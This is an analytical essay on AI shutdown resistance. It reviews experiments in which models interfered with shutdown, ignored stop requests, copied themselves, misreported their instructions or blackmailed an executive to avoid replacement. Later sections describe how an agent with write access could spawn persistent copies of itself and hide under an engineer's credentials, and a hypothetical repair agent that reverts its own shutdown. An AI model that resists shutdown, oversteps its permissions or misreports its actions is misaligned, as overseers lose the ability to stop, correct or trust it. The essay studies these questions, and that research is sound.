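Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the Shutdown Problem*, reports, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. An instruction in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 responded much less:

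| What Grok 4 was told about the shutdown | Share of runs with interference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% |
| To allow it (user's message) | 72% |
| To allow it even if the task is unfinished (user's message) | 67% |
| That allowing it takes priority over any other instruction (user's message) | 2% |
| To allow it (system prompt) | 97% |

The first and last figures come from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives the same two figures, rounded. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, quotes Palisade's finding that the system prompt change made most models, not just Grok 4, more likely to resist.

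### The dispute over unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their outputs, built its own version of the maths test. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), argues that unclear priorities explain the interference with shutdown better than a survival drive does.

The team used a stricter measure than Palisade. A model counted as complying only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Saving its answers or looking around the file system first counted as non-compliance. Subtracting the rates below from 100% therefore does not give figures comparable to Palisade's.

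| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a message announced one | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown came before everything else, and to keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the main task or avoid losing progress. In 89% of those episodes, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

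The team then gave o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini the clarified instructions, and neither tried to avoid the shutdown in over 500 samples. In a final experiment, the order to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

A model with perfect scores could still fail on rare occasions. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, about one in twenty series of 1,000 episodes would contain no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Google DeepMind acknowledges that larger samples might reveal failures and that resistance might return in a modified environment.

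Palisade responded in October 2025 with its results from the stricter wordings. It argued that because resistance had persisted, ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). DeepMind had already tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. DeepMind took this as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording.

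Both teams tried wordings that gave the shutdown instruction priority, but DeepMind's also told the model how to comply, by continuing to ask for problems. Thorstad gives weight to this addition. But some of the confused models did nothing, which DeepMind counted as a failure to comply. Palisade counted only successful interference, so this confusion can't explain its remaining cases. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the system-prompt result, since a model unsure which instruction ranked higher should have found the shutdown instruction easier to obey when it came from the developer.

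An outside replication supports DeepMind on the narrower point. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes how a participant in a one-week research sprint ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini in December 2025. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording adapted from DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. The replication used Palisade's measure of resistance, so the difference between Palisade's and DeepMind's results doesn't come only from how they counted it.

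DeepMind's post also drew an objection that its experiments don't address. One commenter argued that the models had reasoned that staying on would help them reach their goal, but gave explicit instructions more weight. On this view, a developer could suppress each bad consequence of such reasoning only by naming it in the prompt. Another commenter replied that pursuing a goal someone has just assigned is different from holding a goal across all situations, and that Palisade's test provides evidence only of the first. A developer can restrict an assigned goal with a sentence in the prompt, but a model might disregard that sentence if it conflicted with a goal the model holds in all situations.

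Thorstad accepts that some models resist in some situations, but doubts that we can learn much from this about catastrophic risk. He argues that whether a model complied made no difference to anyone's safety in the maths test, that the evidence comes from one study of one task, and that clearer instructions make models resist less. He also points out that most of the resistance comes from Grok 4. That is true when the instruction is in the user's message, but with no instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

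### Anthropic's replacement scenario

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, giving each an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day, and also learned a damaging secret about him. According to *The Law of Stop*, the leading models blackmailed him with the secret in 79% to 96% of runs.

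The scenario is much further from ordinary use than the maths test. Anthropic's researchers deliberately removed the less harmful ways for a model to reach its goal, and they stressed that the situation was artificial. Fortune (2026) reports that they had not seen such behaviour in Claude's actual deployment. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Claude also resorted to blackmail more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

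Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, had found much lower rates in December 2024. Chin reports that OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests in which it was given a strongly worded goal and messages showing that it would be replaced. Apollo said the tests measured whether o1 could find such a strategy, not how often it would use one in normal work.

### Current models

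The 2025 figures are for models that their developers have since replaced. The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model released since October 2025, beginning with Haiku 4.5, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. Anthropic tested its own models, however, and used a well-known test. The test also covers blackmail and similar acts, not whether a model stops when told to.

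The broadest recent evidence comes from outside the large developers. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings of AI agents at work, each up to a chosen point, and inserted a request to stop. A model then had to respond as if the work so far were its own. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Simply continuing to work counted as a failure to stop.

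The tests covered seven models and six requests, such as "Stop now, please" and a notice that the work had used 95% of its budget. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents). There were 50 recordings from each source and ten stopping points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

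The first four columns of figures show the percentage of requests after which the model did not stop. The last column shows how often it stopped when it should have carried on.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
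| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The four models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always stopped when they could check the request. Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in files that the agents had to read, as an attacker might. Gemini obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one (last column). A model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so some of the "non-compliance" in the fourth column of figures may be reasonable caution.

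On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to stop came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some failures were minor. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

These percentages can't be compared with Palisade's to show a trend. Grok 4 interfered with a shutdown mechanism in its environment, whereas Grok 4.6 only had to answer a request, and the researchers blocked any commands it issued. Models that failed to stop had usually just continued their task. The test also can't detect a model that tries to prevent anyone from sending the request. OpenAI has disclosed a related case in which an internal model considered arranging its own restart and then dropped the idea, according to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026).

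Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing less reliable. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks. For SWE-chat they averaged 0.79, about the same as for transcripts of genuine use. The SWE-chat figures are therefore the better guide to how these models would respond to a developer, at least in software work.

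### Four explanations

At least four different causes could lead a model to interfere with its shutdown:

- **Finishing the task.** The model acts to complete its work, and the shutdown is in the way. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, applied to a small assignment.
- **Ambiguous instructions.** The model has two orders that conflict and no clear rule about which comes first.
- **Imitation.** The model learned from text in which machines fight for their lives, and continues the pattern when a situation resembles those stories.
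- **Valuing continuation for itself.** The model is disposed to keep itself running even when nothing else depends on it. Only this one is a self-preservation motive in the full sense.

More than one of these can be at work in the same run. They do make different predictions, however, about what happens when researchers change the experiment:

| Change | Finishing the task | Ambiguous instructions | Imitation | Valuing continuation |
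|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the shutdown clearly first | Resistance falls if the model obeys the new priority | Resistance disappears | Little change | Resistance continues unless obedience outweighs it |
| Order the shutdown after the task | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears | Resistance may continue | Resistance continues |
| Warn that the model will never run again | No change | No change | Resistance rises | Resistance rises |
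| Train on stories of AIs that behave well | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls | Uncertain |

The change in the second row best distinguishes between the explanations. When DeepMind made it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting shutdown. This is strong evidence against a strong wish to continue in these models, though a mild wish could still give way to any direct order. DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference either.

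The third change, warning models that shutdown would be permanent, gave mixed results. When Schlatter and colleagues told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. They cautioned that the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, and playing along with a fictional threat is closer to imitation. A similar warning in DeepMind's tests had no effect once the priorities were clear.

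Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to problems that can be checked. A commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the models were acting as if someone were still grading them, and so rewrote the instructions to award points for allowing the shutdown. Across o3, codex-mini and two settings of o4-mini, resistance fell to 1 run in 400. With a line like "never run again" added, it was 4 in 400. The commenter had refined the wording on two of the four set-ups, which biases those results towards less resistance, but not on o3, which resisted in none of its 200 runs. These results suggest that any survival drive in these models is weak, since they rarely resisted when the task called for a shutdown.

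A tendency to finish the work is harder to distinguish from confusion about priorities, because a clear priority rule should reduce both. *ShutdownMod* reports results that help distinguish them. The request "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task" leaves no priority to work out, yet Qwen failed to stop after 18% of these requests on SWE-chat. Kimi confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked to postpone because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-bench, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and responses that called the work nearly finished also became more common. A tendency to finish the work can explain these cases, which are hard to attribute to unclear priorities.

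The models' own explanations deserve less weight. In *ShutdownMod*, models said the task came first in 22% of the failures on Terminal-Bench and expressed doubts about the request in 39%. They gave no reason in more than half of the failures on SWE-bench. In Palisade's test, some models reported that they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when their instructions were to allow it.

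Anthropic thinks the main cause of the blackmail is imitation of "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Its evidence is the fourth change in the table. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on explanations of its principles and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and Chin reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. According to Anthropic's public summary, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, this training improved behaviour even in tests quite unlike the stories. Training on prompts close to the blackmail test also lowered the blackmail rate, but did not improve behaviour elsewhere.

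This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but they might be overriding a tendency that has another source. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to compare two models trained identically, except that one model's training data contained no stories about self-preserving machines.

Another experiment involved no unfinished task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the old system and once as the new one. Suppose the old system scores 80 and the new one 81. If the model answers as the old system that the gain isn't worth the disruption, but as the new system that the company should upgrade, its answer has changed only because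 of its role. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which this happened.

The reversal rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither an unfinished task nor a disputed order to stop can explain the reversals, but a model that argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same score. In the second role, the model argues for installing a system that isn't running yet, which is advocacy rather than self-preservation. The results could therefore reflect either imitation or a real preference.

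The test may also measure something different from Palisade's. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b, reversed itself in 70% of scenarios when set to reason briefly and in 38% when set to reason at length. In Palisade's maths test, extra reasoning didn't noticeably affect most models, but it more than doubled interference by o4-mini.

The same difficulty arises whenever a model only has to choose between continuing and stopping. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of one very small model, measured this choice and warned that a preference for continuing does not demonstrate a motive. A convincing test of the fourth explanation would have to give the model no task to finish and no character to play, and the model would have to take the shutdown to be real. If, to stay on, the model then gave up something else it reliably pursues,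 and did so under many different wordings, the other three explanations would account for little of its behavior.

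## How being kept running differs from wanting to survive

Anyone who watches an operator kill the chatbot five times, and watches it return five times, may well conclude that it is trying to survive. Written out, the reasoning has four lines:

1. When an operator stops the chatbot, it comes back.
2. Whatever comes back after a stop preserves itself.
3. Whatever preserves itself has a motive to survive.
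4. Therefore the chatbot has a motive to survive.

The chatbot does come back, as long as some record above the stopped part still specifies it. But "preserves itself" can mean at least three things: that something continues or returns, whatever the cause; that its own activity helps to keep it going; or that it has a self-preservation motive, a disposition to choose actions because they keep it running or unchanged.

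| Meaning of "preserves itself" | Does whatever comes back preserve itself? | Does whatever preserves itself have a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| It continues or returns, whatever the cause | Yes | No: a puddle returns with every rain |
| Its own activity helps to keep it going | No: controllers restart a chatbot whose process has ended | No: a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it |
| It chooses actions because they keep it going | No: a program that only prints the time comes back too | Yes, by definition |

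Every row contains a "no", so the argument fails on any single meaning. It sounds convincing because readers accept the weak meaning when thinking about restarts, then switch to the strong one without noticing when thinking about motives.

The argument also shifts from the service to the model. The infrastructure restores a service, whose new process may run a different model, but most people would take the conclusion to be about the model.

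The controllers would restore the chatbot whether or not the model wanted to survive, so the restart is not evidence for or against such a motive.

### Purpose as feedback

A defender of the argument could call the puddle an unfair comparison, because a controller measures, compares and corrects, which looks much more like trying. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines of this kind really do have purposes. The idea grew out of a wartime project in which, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

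Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object's behaviour by looking only at what goes in and what comes out. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock isn't purposeful in this sense, because its orderly motion isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve its owner's purpose but has none of its own, since the owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target has a purpose, and it uses negative feedback, meaning that its remaining error controls what it does next. Some feedback systems also predict, as a cat does when it runs to where a mouse will be. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it without predicting.

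The ReplicaSet controller belongs with the amoeba, because it counts the Pods that exist now and doesn't forecast failures. Let *d* be the number of Pods in the spec and *n* the number it counts. The controller acts on the error

*e* = *d* − *n*.

By the 1943 definition, the controller therefore has the purpose of bringing *e* to zero. This keeps the chatbot running when *d* is 3, but makes the controller terminate every copy when *d* is 0. The torpedo is an even clearer case of purpose without self-preservation, since it destroys itself by reaching its goal.

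Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, report a well-known complaint that the definition is circular, because it explains goals by feedback and then explains feedback as regulation towards a goal. This matters little in a cluster, where anyone can read the goal in the spec without watching the controller. Nobody can look up a language model's goals this way, so an observer has to infer them from its behaviour, and several goals may fit.

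### Systems that keep themselves going

Feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not what keeps the system in existence. Mark Bickhard, a theorist at Lehigh University who has worked on that question for decades, separates two kinds of stability in his article *Process Metaphysics*. An atom stays as it is until something with enough energy disrupts it, whereas a candle flame lasts only as long as oxygen flows in and waste gases flow out. A hosted model resembles both, since its weights can sit on a disk for years with little upkeep, but its running process stops as soon as the power is cut.

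Some systems are kept going entirely from outside, while others help maintain themselves. Bickhard's *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation* describes laboratory chemical baths that keep reacting only because outside pumps feed them from reservoirs. It calls a candle flame "self-maintenant" because the flame's heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion, vaporises the wax, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen. A bacterium can also change its method when conditions change, swimming on while sugar becomes more plentiful and tumbling when it becomes scarcer. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, which a candle flame lacks because it cannot seek out another candle when its wax runs low.

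The chatbot is most like the chemical bath. Its electricity, its node and the controllers that restart it all come from outside, and nothing it does while answering users helps to restart it. Its answers may contribute indirectly by bringing in money for the servers, but only if the company decides to spend it that way.

Even a system that does maintain itself needn't have a motive. Bickhard claims that an activity which helps a system persist has a function for that system and can succeed or fail at it, but he doesn't claim that the flame wants to burn. *Living systems*, a paper on the related idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, opens by noting that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Christensen and Bickhard count cities, which clearly don't fear death, as self-generating systems alongside species and cells.

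Other philosophers think self-maintenance shows even less. García-Valdecasas argues that lifeless chemistry, such as a reaction sped up by its own products, fits the usual definitions without having any purpose. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, criticises the claim that this kind of organisation gives a system purposes independent of any observer. The dispute matters a good deal for biology but changes little for the chatbot, because neither side derives a motive from self-maintenance.

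### Responding to changed consequences

A more direct way to identify a system's goal is to change what its actions lead to and see whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

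Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and because of ice it ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

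compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now let an experimenter move the cheese so that *q* = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change should go left. By varying *p* and *q* and watching for such switches, the experimenter can work out that the mouse is choosing, and that it is choosing for the sake of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. The ReplicaSet controller would fail in the same way if a fault made each request for a new Pod delete an existing one. With two Pods running and three set in the spec, the controller would request another, which would leave one. It would then request two more, and soon there would be none. It would keep requesting Pods and never try deleting one instead.

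Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. Language models are hard to classify this way because they can respond to new information in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. When Google DeepMind moved the shutdown to after the maths task, so that it no longer interrupted the models' work, they stopped resisting it. They seem to have adapted to the changed consequence, although the clearer instructions could also explain the result.

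To test for a self-preservation motive, an experimenter would vary whether an action keeps the system running, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the system acts differently.

### Four tests

An operator can try this by making four changes to the hosted chatbot. The predictions for a model with a self-preservation motive assume that it understands what is happening, has tools it could use to interfere, and values its continuation more than obedience.

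The simplest way to shut down the chatbot is to set the desired number of copies to zero in the Git file. The controllers then terminate the chatbot and leave it off. A model that wanted to survive would try to prevent the edit, delay it or get someone to reverse it.

The operator could also leave the number at three and block the usual means of recovery, for instance by removing the ReplicaSet controller's permission to create Pods. After the next failure, the controller requests a new Pod, gets an error, waits and repeats the request, for months if the permission isn't restored. A cluster has some alternatives, such as using another node when one fails, but engineers built them in beforehand. A model that wanted to survive might look for a route nobody had planned, such as copying its weights to another machine or persuading an employee to restart it.

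An email saying that the chatbot will close on Friday has no effect on the controllers, because they act on the records. The controllers restore the chatbot after it stops, but the model can't do anything once its process has ended, so it would have to resist, or set something up, beforehand. A model that wanted to survive would therefore start to behave differently between the announcement and Friday.

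The last change is to put a different model behind the same name. The controllers install and maintain the new model just as they did the old one. A model that wanted to survive would object or try to keep its old weights running if it identified with those weights. If it identified with the chatbot's name and saved notes instead, it might welcome the stronger weights as an improvement. Accepting replacement is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't want to survive.

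| Change | What the controllers do | What a model with a self-preservation motive does | Why another model might do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the desired number to zero | Terminate every copy and restore none | Tries to prevent, delay or reverse the edit | It has a task to finish or doubts that the order is genuine |
| Block the usual recovery | Repeat the same request | Looks for a route nobody planned | It treats the block as one more obstacle to its task |
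| Announce a shutdown | Nothing until a record changes | Acts before the deadline | It is saving its users' work |
| Replace the model under the same name | Install and maintain the new model | Objects or tries to keep its old weights running | It judges the new model worse, or imitates fiction |

The last column shows why researchers should combine the tests and repeat them when the model has no task left to finish. Compliance is also hard to interpret, because a model might have a motive to survive but give obedience priority, or it might recognise the test.

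Engineers can also make a controller preserve itself. Suppose the company writes its own controller, runs it in a Deployment, and includes that Deployment among the records the controller restores from Git. If someone deletes the Deployment, a copy of the controller that hasn't yet shut down recreates it. This controller is self-maintenant in Bickhard's sense. But it handles its own record like any other, so when an operator sets its number of copies to zero in Git, it makes the change and shuts down. A badly designed version might rewrite the Git file whenever someone lowered that number. It would then resist the first change in the table without understanding what it was doing. An operator could show this lack of understanding by blocking its access to Git, because the controller would only repeat the failed edit.

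Goal-directedness probably comes in degrees. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier accounts of agency, and whether a cluster qualifies depends on the account. One defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states, which a cluster normally does. Another requires self-awareness, planning and flexibility, among other things, and a controller has almost none of these. A language model with tools falls somewhere in between, and is probably closer to meeting the second account when its tasks run for days. The four tests are about whether a system's goal is its own survival, which is separate from how strongly it pursues a goal, as the torpedo shows.

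### Does the cause matter if the service stays up?

Dangerous advice from the chatbot does the same harm to a user who follows it, whether controllers or the chatbot's own motive kept it running. The cause matters when someone tries to stop the harm.

If only controllers keep a service running, an operator who changes the highest record can expect the service to stay off. The controllers will not raise the number again later, and they react to a rehearsal just as they would to a real emergency, so a company can practise the removal and rely on the result. If a model has a motive to continue and the tools to act on it, the same edit may make it react, and the operator has to consider whether it has already copied itself or persuaded a colleague to help it. A successful rehearsal is also less reassuring, since the model may have known it was a rehearsal.

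Chin also argues that the remedy for resistance depends on its source. If it came from a motive inside the system, a developer would have to restrain something internal. If it comes from an ordinary goal combined with the situation, as Chin thinks it did in the experiments so far, the developer can change the goal, the information the agent receives, the actions it may take or the supervision around it. Persistence also makes agents useful, because an agent that gives up at every setback can't complete a long project, but one that never gives up may treat an order to stop as another setback. Such an agent needs a remedy that a controller doesn't, even if it has no wish to survive.

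### The company and its cluster as one agent

According to Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. By the same reasoning, the chatbot, its controllers, the engineers and the owners might together form an agent. If requests for new Pods began deleting them, an engineer would notice and repair the software. If the chatbot makes money, this larger system has a reason to keep it running.

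The larger system is probably an agent by this definition. The same method can also identify its goal. If a rival's model would please customers equally well at half the price, the company would replace its current model, because it makes choices based on income. OpenAI treated GPT-4o in roughly this way, restoring it when paying users objected and removing it when the company judged the replacements ready. A company may well act to keep itself in business, but that doesn't mean its model wants to keep running.

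This reply works because the model plays no part in the decisions that keep it running. If a chatbot talked its engineers out of retiring it, the company's motives would no longer fully explain why it was still running.

### Selection without a motive

Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Selection is one such process, and it can favour traits that aid survival even if nobody aims for them.

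Suppose a company starts with 50 services that are easy to remove and 50 that are hard to remove. Every year it removes half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. After three years, about 6 easy services and 36 hard ones are left, so the hard ones now make up about 85% of the total, even though no service has changed or done anything to stay. Some of Koomey and Taylor's comatose servers may still be running because they were hard to remove.

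This only sorts the services that already exist. For survival traits to accumulate over generations, new services have to inherit whatever kept the old ones going. That could happen if engineers set up each new service by copying the configuration of one that had lasted.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects something like this for AI as a whole. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. Competition between companies and between armed forces would then favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and explains that "selfish" here means expanding the influence of AI at human expense, which does not require malice. An AI that put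 thousands of people out of work would be selfish in this sense even if it had no idea what a human was. The argument therefore does not support inferring a motive from survival, because the systems that survive need not have motives at all, but it does suggest that the absence of a motive is less reassuring than it might seem.

Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame*, substantially revised in January 2026, argues that AI systems are selected for task performance rather than survival. Evolution selected whole organisms, which had to live long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else about them. AI developers select parameters, model designs and training procedures by how well the results perform tasks. Whether an individual system keeps running isn't part of that measure. Even an intermediate version that performs badly contributes, because the training algorithm uses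 its errors to improve the next one, whereas an organism that dies without offspring passes nothing on.

Drexler compares AI to domestic animals. Breeders chose dogs for company and cattle for docility and milk, and many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. He expects AI to evolve towards pleasing people, which he considers dangerous in its own way because a system can give people what they seem to want and still damage their judgement.

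He accepts that AI systems can try to preserve themselves, having learned the pattern from human writing or acquired it through reinforcement learning or a poor design choice. He calls this contingent agency, as opposed to a foundational drive that organises the whole system, and thinks developers can change what they have put there. He also argues that the burden of proof is uneven, because his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only some designs that don't. He sets his own burden too low, because the existence of safe designs doesn't show which designs competing companies will choose, and Hendrycks is worried about those choices.

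The philosopher Maarten Boudry sides with Drexler. His essay *What Does AI Want?* argues that a moth's deceptive wing pattern serves an interest because genes for better patterns leave more copies. He writes that a deployed language model has no comparable stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. A commenter on the essay disagreed, citing the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents stole credentials and used short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The commenter called this functional self-preservation. But on the commenter's own account, the agents were protecting the objective they had been given, which is the same kind of reason Omohundro's chess robot has. The example doesn't show that selection had given them a drive to survive.

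Boudry's claim is also a little too strong because developers decide which models to keep partly by how users respond, so a model that users like may stay in service longer. GPT-4o did, and some of the traits that kept it in service may have passed to its successors, since OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's supporters to shape them. This weak form of inheritance fits Drexler's prediction that selection favours systems that please people. It is also a small instance of the mechanism Hendrycks's argument depends on, in which a trait that delays a system's removal spreads to later systems.

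The two accounts therefore differ less about the mechanism than about who controls it. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He grants that millions of rounds of selection in the wild could produce systems with a drive to survive, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

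His opponents in that exchange, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, are less confident that control will last. In a paper announced in April 2026 by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, cites self-deploying agents and automated searches for better prompts and models, and proposes controlling replication and applying selection pressures against deception. Stuff, a news site, reports that they accept that breeder-like control would lower the risk, but think an evolvable system might always escape it. They also suggest that a language model could find code that would help it replicate and add that code to itself, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

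Ordinary replication in Kubernetes leaves very little room for evolution, because a replacement starts from the original image and inherits only what the old copy saved. For most hosted models, the developer decides what to train next and which traits to carry over. The developer can reject a trait that users like, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o.

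## AI agents that can change the desired state

Engineers write the file that sets how many copies of the chatbot run, and the chatbot's replies can't change it. If the company connects a model to tools and gives it permission to edit the records of the desired state, the model, like the engineers, can change what the controllers enforce.

An agent with write access would need only one successful request to the API server to create a Deployment for a second copy of itself. The controllers would then maintain the copy through ordinary self-healing, even long after the first agent had ended. In Palisade's maths test, o3 had to interfere while the shutdown was approaching, but an agent with write access could act weeks earlier.

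The controllers treat the agent's record like any other. The API server checks whether an account has permission to make a request, but has no information about the reason for it. An operator who finds an unexplained Deployment can search the request log, if the company keeps one. The log identifies the agent only if the agent has its own account, because an agent using an engineer's credentials appears under the engineer's name.

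### Agents that repair clusters

Companies have a practical reason to let AI agents change the desired state, because a controller can't correct a mistake in it, such as a liveness probe that gives a large model too little time to load.

Vendors now sell AI agents that do this kind of work. Help Net Security's *Komodor's self-healing capabilities remediate issues* describes Klaudia, an agent from the software company Komodor. Klaudia monitors the programs in a cluster, investigates faults, and repairs common ones such as crashing Pods, wrong settings and failed updates. Komodor's platform can also change how much processor time and memory a program reserves, and move programs between nodes to cut costs.

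Komodor lets customers choose whether a person approves each repair ("with or without a human in the loop") and set limits on the automation in advance, and it keeps a log of what the platform does. The announcement doesn't list the permissions a customer has to grant, and it gives little evidence of reliability. In a customer testimonial, a director at Cisco credits the product with an estimated 40% fewer support tickets and an improvement of more than 80% in repair time, but gives no count of repairs that went wrong.

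When Argo CD's self-heal option is on, a lasting repair must be made in the Git repository, which is the highest record in the chatbot's case. An agent can either propose a change there for an engineer to approve or have permission to commit changes itself. Direct commits avoid waking an engineer at night, which is much of the reason for buying the agent, but they place the agent above every controller in the cluster.

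### An agent on its own list of services

Suppose the company instructs a repair agent to keep all 21 services in its main cluster available. The agent runs in the same cluster, so it is one of the 21. On Friday an engineer decides the agent costs too much and sets its number of copies to zero in Git.

Argo CD may take two or three minutes to detect the edit. Meanwhile the agent, which checks every new commit for mistakes, finds that this one will take a listed service offline. Last month it reverted a similar commit, in which a typo had removed the payment service, and the engineers were grateful. It reverts this one too, so it keeps running.

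The agent treated its own entry exactly as it had treated the payment service's. The company had made keeping the agent running part of the agent's task, though the engineer may well conclude that the agent is trying to save itself.

To put rough numbers on this, count the hours that each listed service is available and add them together. If the agent is off for a week, its own entry loses 168 hours. The other 20 services lose a little as well, because faults last longer with no agent to repair them. If that comes to half an hour each, the total loss is

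168 + 20 × 0.5 = 178 service-hours.

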